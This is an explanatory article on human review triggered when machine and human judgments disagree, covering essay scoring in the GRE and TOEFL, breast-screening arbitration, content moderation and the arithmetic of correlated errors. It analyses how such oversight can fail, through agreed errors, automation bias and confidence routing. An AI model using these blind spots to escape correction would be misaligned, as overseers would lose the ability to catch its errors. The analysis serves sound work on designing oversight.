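# Human review of disagreements between machine and human scores: does it provide real oversight?

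## What discrepancy-triggered review is and when it counts as oversight

Discrepancy-triggered review is a way of catching mistakes when a person and a machine both judge the same item. If their judgments differ by more than a set amount, the item goes to another person; otherwise the result stands. Some examinations, cancer screening programmes and online platforms work this way. The method appeals to organisations largely because it saves money. A second human judgment on every essay or X-ray is expensive and a machine's judgment is cheap, so they use an additional person only where the first two judgments conflict.

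The arrangement also looks like human oversight of a machine, which laws increasingly require. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. By that standard, whether a second look at disputed cases qualifies depends on which cases come up for review and what the reviewer does with them.

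### One case from each field

Suppose a trained rater gives a candidate's essay 4 out of 6, and a scoring program, which computes its score from features of the text, gives it a 2. If the testing organisation has set its *discrepancy threshold*, the difference that triggers a review, at one point, a second rater reads the essay. If the program had also given it a 4, nobody would have looked again. Tests differ in how they use the program's score. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule for an American graduate admissions test in which the program's score is only a *check score*, which determines whether another human must read the essay but never enters the result. If the organisation instead combines the program's score with the human score, it is a *contributory score*.

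In breast screening, the judgments are usually decisions about whether a patient needs further tests, rather than numerical scores. For example, a radiologist may see no reason for further tests on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), while an AI system marks a region of the same image as suspicious. Any such conflict is enough to trigger a review. The *first reader* is the radiologist or the AI, whichever has its judgment recorded first. The *reviewer* is the person who settles the disagreement. Testing organisations call this person an adjudicator, while screening programmes use the term arbitrator and call the step *arbitration*. The British government's *Breast screening* guidance (2016, since withdrawn) allowed a single arbitrator or a small panel to decide cases on which the image readers disagreed.

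The other fields can also use two measures from screening. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a reader flags, so a reader who flags 8 of 10 cancers has a sensitivity of 80%. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that a reader clears, so a reader who clears 950 of 1,000 healthy women has a specificity of 95%. Neither figure means much alone, because a reader who recalled every woman for more tests would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

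Suppose a platform's classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) labels a post as hate speech, but a moderator concludes that its writer was quoting an insult in order to condemn it. If a rule then sends the post to a second moderator, that is discrepancy-triggered review. Platforms also use *confidence routing*, which sends a case to a person because the classifier's confidence is low, with no human judgment to compare against. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes this for new classifiers, where review teams can make the final call if the classifier has low confidence about whether content breaks the rules. Confidence routing misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Discrepancy-triggered review can catch some of these because a person has judged the same item and had the chance to disagree.

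### What can bend a reviewer's judgment

In a *blind review*, the reviewer does not see the earlier judgments. Many of the difficulties in later sections arise when the reviewer does see them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to judge closer to a value one has already seen. For example, a rater who knows the program gave a 2 may give a 3 when they would otherwise have given a 4. Any number can have this effect, including a human colleague's score.

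*Automation bias* means following a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. It can also occur when the machine flags nothing, as when a radiologist passes quickly over a region because the AI left it unmarked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard description of automation bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The opposite failing is *over-rejection*, which can look like admirable independence. The reviewer dismisses the machine's correct calls along with its wrong ones, perhaps after a run of false alarms.

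### Three conditions for oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions and is not a formality. Sterz and colleagues conclude that an overseer needs four things to achieve this: the power to affect the system or its results, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. For the review of disagreements, these requirements amount to three conditions: the review must reach the cases that are wrong, the reviewer must add information that the machine did not supply, and the reviewer's decision must be able to change the outcome.

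The trigger determines whether incorrectly scored cases reach a reviewer, and the reviewer's skill cannot make up for a bad one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a search for cues that something has gone wrong. One example they give is a gap between a model's output and a valid outside benchmark. In discrepancy-triggered review, the human reader's judgment serves as that benchmark. When the human and the machine are wrong in the same way, an *agreed error*, there is no gap to trigger a review.

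The British *Arbitration guidance* concludes that an arbitrator in screening can raise the specificity of the reading but not its sensitivity. This holds when arbitration is compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flags. The arbitrator sees only cases that one reader flagged and the other cleared, and can remove the false alarms among them. A cancer that both readers cleared never reaches the arbitrator, who therefore cannot add to the cancers already flagged and may mistakenly dismiss one. Compared with always following one particular reader, however, arbitration can raise sensitivity, because it catches some cancers that this reader missed. On platforms, even more cases can escape this kind of review. Meta's *How technology detects violations*, updated in 2023, reports that most of the company's removals happen automatically, often before anyone sees the post. When no one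 has seen a post, there is no human judgment for the machine's to differ from, so no disagreement can trigger a review.

An arbitrator can add information by comparing the mammogram with earlier images of the same woman, and a moderator can add it by knowing how a certain group of users talks. A careful second reading of the essay also counts. A ruling that rests on the machine's output alone adds nothing. The EDPS observes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from an automated system, the process is in effect automated, whoever signs the decision. A reviewer who sides with the human colleague out of loyalty adds no information either. The overseer's self-control and intentions also matter, since a reviewer who is exhausted or only wants to empty the queue has little to add, however well qualified.

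Power over the outcome is usually the easiest condition to meet on paper, but reviewers may lack it in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment services, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In scoring, a reviewer may have only partial power. If the organisation averages the reviewer's score with an earlier one, a reviewer who is certain that an essay deserves a 2 can only bring a 4 down to a 3.

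### The two overturning rates

One can measure whether reviewers add their own judgment by how often they reverse the machine when it is wrong and how often they reverse it when it is right. These two figures are called the *overturning rates*.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the machine and the human reader disagree every time, so exactly one of them is right in each case. The machine is wrong in 40 cases and the human reader in the other 60. Reviewers reverse 75% of the machine's wrong calls and 10% of its right ones.

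| | Machine wrong (40 cases) | Machine right (60 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reverses the machine | 30 errors corrected | 6 new errors |
| Reviewer upholds the machine | 10 errors remain | 54 correct calls stand |

The reviewers missed 10 errors and introduced 6, leaving 16 after review. Always accepting the machine's call would have left 40 errors, and always accepting the human reader's would have left 60, so the reviewers clearly helped. The machine was wrong in 30 of the 36 calls they reversed (83%) but in only 10 of the 64 they upheld (16%), so a reversal from these reviewers is good evidence that the machine made a mistake.

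When the two rates are equal, reviewers' reversals carry no information about which of the machine's calls are wrong. Reviewers who reverse 90% of the machine's wrong calls and 90% of its right ones correct 36 errors and create 54, which leaves 58 errors. They overrule the machine in 90 cases out of 100, but only 36 of those 90 calls were wrong. That is 40%, the same proportion as among all the disputes, so reversing 90% of the calls at random would do as well on average. The same holds for any other pair of equal rates, including zero and zero, where reviewers accept every call the machine makes.

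In general, if *w* is the share of disputes in which the machine is wrong, *a* the rate at which reviewers reverse its wrong calls and *b* the rate at which they reverse its right ones, then

share of errors after review = *w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Review is better than accepting the machine's score when *wa* is larger than (1 − *w*)*b*, that is, when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Reviewers who can tell right scores from wrong ones can still fail to meet this condition. If the machine were wrong in only 5 of the 100 disputes, the same reviewers, with the same rates of 75% and 10%, would correct about 4 errors and introduce 9 or 10, so the programme would make fewer errors without them.

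Experiments on AI advice use similar measures. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and may then revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the disagreements into four outcomes, according to who was right at the start and whether the participant switched, and calculates two measures from them. Relative self-reliance is how often participants keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI-reliance is how often they give up a wrong answer when the advice is correct. In the worked example, these would be 75% and 90%. The parallel is imperfect because participants in such experiments are deciding whether to change their own answer, while a reviewer usually judges a disagreement they weren't part of.

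### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer overruled the machine, tends to be the easiest figure to produce for organisations that publish anything about their reviewers, but it does not measure how many errors the reviewers correct. In the worked example, the override rate is 36% and 16 errors remain. Reviewers who reversed 36 cases at random would have the same override rate but leave about 47 errors. The number remaining could range from 4, if every reversal corrected a wrong call, to 76, if every reversal overturned a right one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example for accuracy, in which a single rate of following the AI is compatible with anything from 33.3% to 100% correct decisions.

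The override rate combines how ready reviewers are to overrule the machine with how well they choose when to do so. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, which distinguishes the two by counting hits and false alarms separately. The overturning rates also distinguish them. An override rate of 5% could come from excellent reviewers of a machine that is wrong in 5% of disputes, or from reviewers who have almost stopped checking a machine that is wrong in 40%. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the machine may be poor or reviewers may reject its scores too often. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of two common measures in advice experiments: how often people agree with an AI and how often they switch to its answer.

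Final accuracy is a better guide, though it can mislead too. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a team may become more accurate because people get better at telling good advice from bad, or merely because they adopt correct advice more often. In the worked example, reviewers who always sided with the machine would make 40 errors instead of the human reader's 60, without exercising any judgment. If the machine were instead wrong in 60 disputes, reviewers who always rejected its calls would likewise make 40 errors instead of the machine's 60.

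Unequal overturning rates show that reviewers can tell right calls from wrong ones, but not how they do it. Suppose the screen displays the machine's confidence, and reviewers reverse every call below a certain level. If the machine's low-confidence calls are more often wrong, the rates will differ, but all the information will have come from the machine. Blind review helps because a reviewer who has seen neither judgment cannot rely on either.

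Calculating either rate also requires knowing which calls were wrong. In screening, a biopsy or later follow-up can often show this. For an essay, the closest thing to a true score is the one a group of experts would give. In a yes-or-no dispute exactly one side is wrong, but two essay scores can both be wrong, as when the rater gives a 3, the program gives a 5 and the experts would give a 4.

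## How testing programmes detect and settle a disagreement

A testing programme that compares two scores for the same essay needs one rule for deciding when they conflict and another for reaching a result when they do. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American nonprofit that runs the GRE graduate admissions test, published both rules for the test's essays, along with studies of how the rules performed.

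### The check-score rule for GRE essays

ETS's scoring program, e-rater, measures features such as vocabulary, organisation and the proportion of grammatical errors, then combines them in a statistical model to estimate a score (ETS, *How the e-rater Engine Works*). ETS builds the model from human scores, but its *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* says the program "doesn't have the ability to read". A fluent essay with a weak argument can therefore score higher with e-rater than with a person. ETS found this with AI-generated essays, which e-rater scored higher than human raters did.

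In their 2014 chapter, Ramineni and colleagues set out how ETS used the program:

1. One human rater and e-rater each score the essay.
2. If the scores are close enough, the human score becomes the result.
3. If they are not, a second human reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.
4. If the two humans differ by more than a point, ETS obtains another human score.

The discrepancy threshold in step 2 was half a point, according to *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012).

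Suppose the first rater gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 3.2. The gap of 0.8 exceeds the threshold, so a second rater reads the essay. If the second rater gives it a 3, the result is 3.5. If the second rater gives it a 2, the humans are two points apart and a third person has to read it. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, said in 2015 that under 5% of cases needed a third or fourth human. If e-rater had given the essay a 3.6, the first rater's 4 would have been the final score, and no other person would have read the essay.

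E-rater's score isn't used to calculate the final score, but in this example it lowered the candidate's result by half a point because it triggered a reading by a stricter reader. The rule also lets two human scores differ by a full point without a third reading, but lets a human score and e-rater's differ by only half a point. This makes some sense, because the comparison with e-rater checks a result that rests on one human score, while the comparison between two people checks an average of two.

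### What changes when the machine's score counts

In contributory scoring, e-rater's score counts toward the final score. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) tested six ways of computing the contributory score on six samples of essays, then argued for moving the GRE to this approach.

One reason to count the machine's score is consistency. ETS reports that on one of the two GRE essay types, e-rater agreed with a human rater more closely than two human raters agreed with each other. Under the check-score rule, a slightly harsh or generous rater's score stands as long as the gap between the human and machine scores stays under the threshold. Averaging in the machine's score would offset some of the rater's error, but e-rater's systematic errors would then affect every candidate's result.

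The table applies both rules to an essay that a human rater scored 4. For contributory scoring, it assumes a plain average of the two scores and shows two possible thresholds.

| e-rater's score | Check score, 0.5 threshold | Contributory score, 0.5 threshold | Contributory score, 1-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3.2 | Second human reads | Second human reads | 3.6 |
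| 2.8 | Second human reads | Second human reads | Second human reads |

A plain average moves the result by half the gap between the scores, so the threshold also limits how far the machine can move it. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is a quarter of a point. GRE writing scores come in half-point steps, so on a one-essay test an average between 3.75 and 4.25 would almost always round back to 4. At a threshold of one point, the 3.6 in the middle row would round to 3.5, lowering the candidate's score by half a point without anyone rereading the essay. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the choice between check and contributory scoring.

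### Which rule the GRE uses now

ETS's current descriptions of essay scoring do not settle which rule applies. The *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) tells universities that e-rater scores essays as part of their evaluation on a six-point scale, but gives no rule for combining that score with a human score. *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* gives candidates the same description. ETS's e-rater page says the program is used "in conjunction with human ratings", which fits either rule. The page also still describes the old test with two essays.

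Test preparation companies give contradictory accounts of how ETS combines human and machine scores on GRE essays. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* says that ETS averages the two scores when they closely agree, while Open Exam Prep says that the human score stands. The 2017 report by Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman described check scoring as the rule then in use and contributory scoring as its intended replacement, but ETS's current pages do not confirm that the replacement took place.

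The answer matters more now because the test has had only one essay since September 2023. Under check scoring, the candidate's whole writing score is one person's score for that essay, unless e-rater's score disagrees with it. Under contributory scoring, e-rater's score also counts, but candidates cannot find out how much.

### How a worse machine can bring in more human judgment

ETS tested the check-score rule before adopting it for the revised GRE. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Breyer, Attali and colleagues, 2014) describes four phases of testing. The researchers first examined whether human raters were consistent enough across essay questions to build and judge the models on their scores. They then compared eight versions of e-rater for each of the two essay types. Some were specific to one question and others were generic, with and without features that measure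 content. In the third phase, they tried the models on people who had taken the test between March and June 2012 and found that a generic model was good enough for use.

In the fourth phase, the researchers deliberately biased e-rater to simulate a model trained on a less able group of candidates, then applied the check-score rule. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores came closer to those that all-human scoring would have produced.

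This probably happens because a biased machine differs from the first rater more often, so more essays cross the threshold and receive a second human reading. Each of these essays then gets the average of two human scores, much as it would if people did all the scoring. At the extreme, a machine that gave every essay a zero would send nearly all of them to a second rater. The results would match those from using two human raters per essay, with no savings from using the machine.

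Close agreement with all-human scoring is therefore weak evidence that the machine works well. Readers also need the adjudication rate, which shows how much human work produced the agreement. That work can be considerable. ETS reports that more than 655,000 people took the revised GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. If the increase of 5% to 8% means percentage points of all essays, it would have added roughly 65,000 to 105,000 second readings a year.

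The same bias would do more damage under contributory scoring. If e-rater scored every essay 0.4 points too low, a plain average would lower every undisputed result by 0.2 points. Under check scoring, the bias would mainly cost money. However, check scoring protects results only when the machine's errors differ from the rater's, because errors they share don't trigger a review.

### Group differences and the limits of the threshold

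Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, studied an unintended bias. On the GRE, e-rater's average scores for some demographic groups differed notably from human raters' averages. They concluded that check scoring with discrepancy thresholds had kept the bias from adversely affecting candidates' scores, either on single essays or on the whole test.

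Ramineni and Williamson also looked for the cause, using statistical methods and human review of essays. Human raters appeared to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might, for example, refuse to give more than a 3 to any essay without a real argument, however good its grammar. A weighted sum has no such limit, so good grammar can make up for the missing argument. Barkaoui and Woodworth, summarising the study, report that e-rater was less severe than human raters on language errors, gave too much weight to organisation and development, and sometimes gave too little to content. Ramineni and Williamson left open whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault in a given discrepancy. Programmes can apply the check-score rule without knowing this, because it only requires another human opinion.

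Even so, a biased machine can influence results that consist entirely of human scores, because it affects which essays get a second reading. Suppose the essays of one group all deserve a 3. The first raters give a 4 to a quarter of them, a 3 to half and a 2 to the remaining quarter, so their average is correct. If e-rater gives all of these essays a 2.4, the 4s and 3s cross the half-point threshold and are read again. The second readings, which average 3, bring the 4s down to 3.5 on average and leave the average of the 3s unchanged. The 2s are just as wrong as the 4s, but nobody reads them again, so the group's final average is about 2.88.

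An unbiased machine would have sent both the 4s and the 2s for review, and the average would have stayed at 3. The group loses about 0.12 points, well below the 0.3 it would lose if ETS averaged every human score with e-rater's. This is consistent with Ramineni and Williamson's finding, since a loss of this size could be too small to harm candidates in practice. But a programme that relies on a threshold to limit bias should compare how often each group's high and low scores go to review.

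### What to do with conflicting scores

Another reading does not resolve a disagreement by itself. If two raters give an essay a 5 and a 2, and a third gives it a 4, the programme still has to decide what to do with the three scores.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average all three scores | 3.67 |
| Average the closest pair (5 and 4) | 4.5 |
| Replace both original scores with the third rater's, if that person is an expert | 4 |
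| Have the original raters discuss the essay | Whatever they agree on |

With a pass mark of 4, the candidate fails under the first method and passes under the next two. *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson, Penny and Gordon, 2000) studied four methods that testing agencies commonly used and found that the choice of method could change the percentage of papers that pass. It also found that some methods artificially inflate *interrater reliability*, the consistency of scores between raters.

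Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, gives an example of this inflation. An American university had two raters score 113 student assignments on five aspects of writing, and called in a third when they differed by more than a point. It then averaged the two closest scores and usually discarded the other. The university reported reliability coefficients between 0.56 and 0.75, on a scale where a value near zero means the scores are mostly error and one means they contain no error. Szafran recalculated the coefficients from the original two raters' scores and got between 0.09 and 0.47, even though only 11% to 16% of the assignments had needed a third rater on any one aspect.

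Szafran then replaced the scores with random numbers and applied the same procedure. The average coefficient was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 the university had reported for its trained raters. A programme that discards the outlying score before measuring agreement will find agreement even if the raters judged the work badly. To assess the raters, it needs the agreement figure from before the dispute was settled.

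Averaging the closest two of three scores treats the odd score as a mistake. This is reasonable when a rater has misread the question or entered the wrong number, but it is a poor method when raters merely vary in their judgment. Suppose all raters are equally accurate, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. If the average squared error of one reading is 1, averaging two readings reduces it to 0.5 and averaging three reduces it to 0.33. Averaging the closest two of three gives about 0.64, so the programme would pay for a third reading and get a less accurate result than it had with two.

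Under these assumptions, the gap between two raters' scores also doesn't indicate how far their average is from the right score. If an essay deserves a 3, raters who give it a 2 and a 4 produce the correct average, while raters who both give it a 4 are a point too high. It therefore makes little sense to send an essay to a third rater only when the first two disagree. The gap is more useful in check scoring, where the result starts out as one human score, because that score is more likely to be wrong when it is far from e-rater's.

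### How little a third reading can add

The best test of these rules is Hill's (2001) *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, which used data from Pennsylvania's state writing assessment on more than 1,500 students who had each written four essays. Two teams of three people scored every essay on five aspects of writing. Because each team's third scorer had read every essay, not just the disputed ones, Hill could apply different adjudication rules afterwards and see whether they brought the two teams' scores closer together. The strictest rule used the third scorer whenever the first two differed on any aspect.

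| | No third reading | Third reading after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third reading | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the two teams' totals | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between their totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Essays passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The third reading seemed to improve only one measure: the share of essays on which the teams came within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%. But the adjudication rule almost always produced even-numbered totals, which makes agreement within two points more common. When Hill also rounded the unadjudicated totals up to even numbers, the share without adjudication rose to 64%, and most of the gain disappeared. Hill concluded that the study gave no grounds for recommending adjudication as a general process.

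Narrower rules required fewer extra readings but were not much more effective. When essays went to a third scorer only if one scorer had passed them and the other had failed them, 18% needed another reading, and the teams still reached opposite results on 13%. Collecting more writing from each student helped more. With three essays per student, the teams reached opposite results for 8% to 9% of students, and the adjudication rule hardly mattered. They disagreed on 146 of 1,719 students under the most consistent rule and 150 under the least consistent.

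Hill measured consistency between teams, so the study cannot show whether the third scorers were closer to the score that experts would have given. All the scorers were also people, and a program may disagree with a person for reasons that two people would not. Still, the results suggest that another human reading does not necessarily improve the outcome, since the state could have paid for another reading of four in every five essays and gained almost nothing.

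Discussion is the method closest to an exchange of reasons. Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017), in *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*, note that it is popular where resources are limited because it needs no third rater. They found that it could reduce rater bias and help raters understand the scale. It may be most useful before scoring begins. In Szafran's case, a second panel at the same university used the same scale after similar training, but its average reliability on the five aspects was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the first. Members of the second panel recalled that some colleagues had defended their practice scores forcefully, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria. Szafran thinks this may explain the difference but could not test it. A program like e-rater cannot take part in such a discussion, so when it disagrees with a rater,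 only the human raters can talk the essay over.

In *When raters disagree, then what*, Myford and Wolfe (2002) examined an ETS speaking test that used a third rater to settle discrepancies, and found that the procedure could miss other anomalous ratings. They recommended adding a statistical check for unusual patterns across a candidate's ratings and referring suspect cases to an expert before releasing the scores.

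### The objection that only some candidates benefit

State testing programmes in the United States typically have a second rater score only 10% to 20% of written answers, mainly to measure consistency. Palermo argues in *The Quest for Consistency* that settling the disagreements found in this sample is unfair to everyone outside it. In Palermo's example, two students write answers of similar quality. One answer happens to be in the sample. Its two raters give it a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor raises the final score to 1. The other answer has only one rater, who gives it a 0.

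Palermo, who works for the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, offers several remedies. A programme can have two raters score every answer, or adjust scores statistically for how harsh each rater is. It can also mix in answers that experts have already scored, identify raters who do badly on them and rescore those raters' work. With this last remedy, the programme still gives some students an extra reading, but it chooses them because their scores are likely to be wrong.

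The original objection largely doesn't apply to the GRE check-score rule, because e-rater checks every essay and every candidate faces the same threshold. Still, only some candidates get extra readings, which can lower a score as well as raise it. Whether this is fair depends on why e-rater's score differed from the human rater's. If the first rater was careless, the candidate benefits from a second reading. But if e-rater scores a particular style of writing inaccurately, people who write that way will have their scores reopened more often than others for no good reason.

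### The TOEFL's move to confidence routing

ETS has since changed how it uses human raters on the TOEFL, its English test for non-native speakers. In 2024, a person and a program still judged every spoken and written response, and according to ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024), a disagreement led to a second human review. ETS introduced a new version of the test in January 2026. Its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) states that an AI engine will score spoken and written responses on the new version, and that human ratings will train the engine and provide oversight.

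*TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence routing with an added quality check. Human raters score responses on which the engine "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty", and certified raters regularly review a random sample to check quality and inform updates to the model. The manual also states that more than one rater scores each candidate's responses, so it is unclear how often a person reads an ordinary answer. It does not give the confidence level that sends a response to a human or the size of the random sample.

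When the engine scores responses alone, ETS can detect an error made with high confidence only if the response is in the random sample. If ETS sampled 5% of responses, 95 out of 100 such errors would go uncorrected. The sample would still help later candidates, because ETS could use it to estimate the error rate and retrain the engine.

Confidence routing is much cheaper than the old design, and it helps ETS meet its design requirement of reporting scores within 72 hours. It can also catch some errors that the engine and a human rater would both have made. The old design would have let those scores stand because they agreed, while the new one sends the response to a person if the engine is unsure, and that person may read it more carefully.

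How much candidates lose depends on how good the engine is. Manna and colleagues had two people score a random sample of responses and compared their ratings with the engine's.

| Section | Responses | Correlation of the engine with the average of two humans | Correlation of one human with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,914 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Speaking | 1,521 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

One column compares the engine with the average of two human ratings, and the other compares two human raters with each other. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to match, which helps explain why the engine seems to do slightly better than a human rater on writing. Under standard assumptions about rater error, the engine's correlation with one human would be about 0.83 for writing and 0.88 for speaking. For writing, this is only slightly below the correlation between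 two humans. For speaking, the human raters agreed almost perfectly and the engine agreed with them clearly less well, so the case for removing the human score is much weaker. ETS nevertheless describes the same routing for both sections.

Some errors also have no effect on correlations. An engine that scored every response one point too low would have the same correlation with human raters as one that scored them all correctly.

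### State tests and the Massachusetts scoring error

Some American states also rely on machines for most of their essay scoring. According to the education vendor ClassCloud, a spokesperson for New Jersey's education department said that machines alone had scored about 90% of essays on the state's main tests and exit exams the previous year. In Massachusetts, people look at only 10% of the essays, according to *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* by jimkang, a critic of the practice.

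*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a technical fault in the Massachusetts system in 2025 led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays. The errors were spread over 145 school districts, with one or two affected students in each. In mid-July, a teacher in the city of Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches. The problem was resolved in early August.

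ClassCloud stresses that neither the contractor nor the state had caught the error. It also reports that Crocker-Roberge then reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the program took off points without good reason, for instance when students quoted the reading passage without quotation marks.

If the 10% sample was random, people would have read about 140 of the 1,400 essays with faulty scores. But those 140 would have been scattered among some 75,000, and human and machine scores often differ by a point or two for ordinary reasons, so the overall agreement rate would hardly have changed. To notice the problem, someone would have had to look into individual discrepancies, especially extreme ones like a 0 against a 6. Even if reviewers had corrected every faulty score in the sample, about 1,260 essays would still have had wrong scores unless the state had traced the cause.

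The teacher in Lowell provided a human judgment to compare with the machine's, which the routing had not done for most essays. Massachusetts gives districts a period each summer to question preliminary results, and in this case it worked. But this check depends on someone taking the time to compare the essay with the score, and few people are likely to complain about a score that is too high.

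## Which errors a disagreement reveals and which it hides

Errors that the machine and the human share do not trigger a review, so the value of a second judgment depends on how accurate each of them is and how strongly their errors are correlated. For yes-or-no decisions, this relationship can be calculated exactly.

### The arithmetic of agreed errors

Let *h* be the share of cases the human reader gets wrong and *m* the share the machine gets wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in a share *hm* of cases. In practice, their errors tend to fall on the same cases, and the correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same cases.

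To get from *r* to the share of agreed errors, record a 1 for each reader who is wrong on a case and a 0 for each who is right. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the share of agreed errors. Subtracting *hm* from this share gives the covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*h*(1 − *h*)) and √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Rearranging gives

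share of agreed errors = *hm* + *r*√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)).

When only two answers are possible, readers who are both wrong agree, so their errors do not trigger a review. Readers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disputed cases is *h* + *m* minus twice the share of agreed errors. The table shows the results when each reader is wrong in 10% of cases.

| Correlation of errors | Agreed errors | Disputed cases | Share of the machine's errors that are disputed |
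|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Review leaves at least the errors on which both readers agree, because even a reviewer who ruled correctly on every dispute would never see them. If the readers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, this reviewer would leave errors in 5.5% of cases, more than half the error rate of either reader working alone. The reviewer's overturning rates would still be perfect, at 100% for wrong scores and 0% for correct ones, because they cover only disputed cases.

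Disagreements can fail to reveal any of a machine's errors, even when the correlation between human and machine errors is well below 1, if the machine is much more accurate than the person. If the human reader is wrong in 10% of cases and the machine in 2%, the correlation peaks at about 0.43, when the human makes all of the machine's mistakes and some others.

If a human rater and a program both score an essay a point too high, the error cancels out in the difference between their scores. That difference reflects only the errors they don't share, so lowering the discrepancy threshold sends more essays to review but still misses those that both overrated by the same amount.

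### Why fewer disputes can mean worse oversight

Managers cannot tell from a falling disagreement rate alone whether the machine and the human reader have become more accurate or now make more of the same errors. Suppose a programme's disagreement rate falls from 18% to 9%. If the errors are independent, this could happen because both readers cut their error rates from 10% to about 4.7%. They would then agree on a wrong result in only 0.2% of all cases. The disagreement rate would also fall to 9% if both readers still made errors in 10% of cases but the correlation between their errors rose from 0 to 0.5. They would then agree on a wrong result in 5.5% of all cases, about 25 times as many.

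Improving the machine can make the final results worse. If its error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the correlation between its errors and the human scorer's rises from 0 to 0.5, disputes drop from 18% to about 7.5%, but agreed errors, which reviewers never see, rise from 1% to 3.8%. This could happen if the new machine learned more closely from the same people who check it.

### Why people and machines make the same mistakes

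A scoring program learns from scores that people have given. If raters tend to score long essays too generously, the program will learn to do the same, and both will overrate the same long-winded essays. Comparing the program's score with a rater's can still reveal an individual lapse, such as a careless score, because the lapse isn't part of the general pattern the program learned. The comparison is much less useful for detecting a bias that most raters share.

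Machine scoring can also influence how human raters score. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013), an American professional body that opposes machine scoring, argues that computers seem to score as well as people because testing organisations train people to score like computers. For example, it says, raters are told not to judge whether a writer's information is accurate. ETS, by contrast, lists the factual correctness of claims among the things a trained rater can judge. Both may be right, since raters may be able to judge accuracy but be told not to. An essay full of invented facts could then get a high score from both the rater and the program.

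Hao (2026) explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that in tasks about argument and reasoning, scoring programs often use grammar and organisation as indirect signs of deeper quality. A hurried human rater can do the same. Both will then score most essays accurately, since people who write clearly often reason well, but both will overrate a fluent essay that lacks substance.

Some items are hard for everyone. If 80% of cases are easy, with each reader wrong on 2.5% of them, and 20% are hard, with each reader wrong on 40%, then each reader's overall error rate is 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both readers are wrong in 3.25% of all cases, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Nearly all of these agreed errors are in hard cases. A cancer hidden by dense breast tissue is a likely example, because little of it is visible to either the radiologist or the AI.

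Finally, the human reader may have seen the machine's output before judging. Suppose both have an error rate of 10%. If the human copies the machine in a random half of cases and judges the rest independently, the correlation of their errors is exactly 0.5. The human's error rate is still 10%, so checking the human's accuracy would not reveal the copying. Organisations can prevent this by having the human judge first, but that does little about the other causes of correlated errors.

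### Discrepant analysis in diagnostic testing

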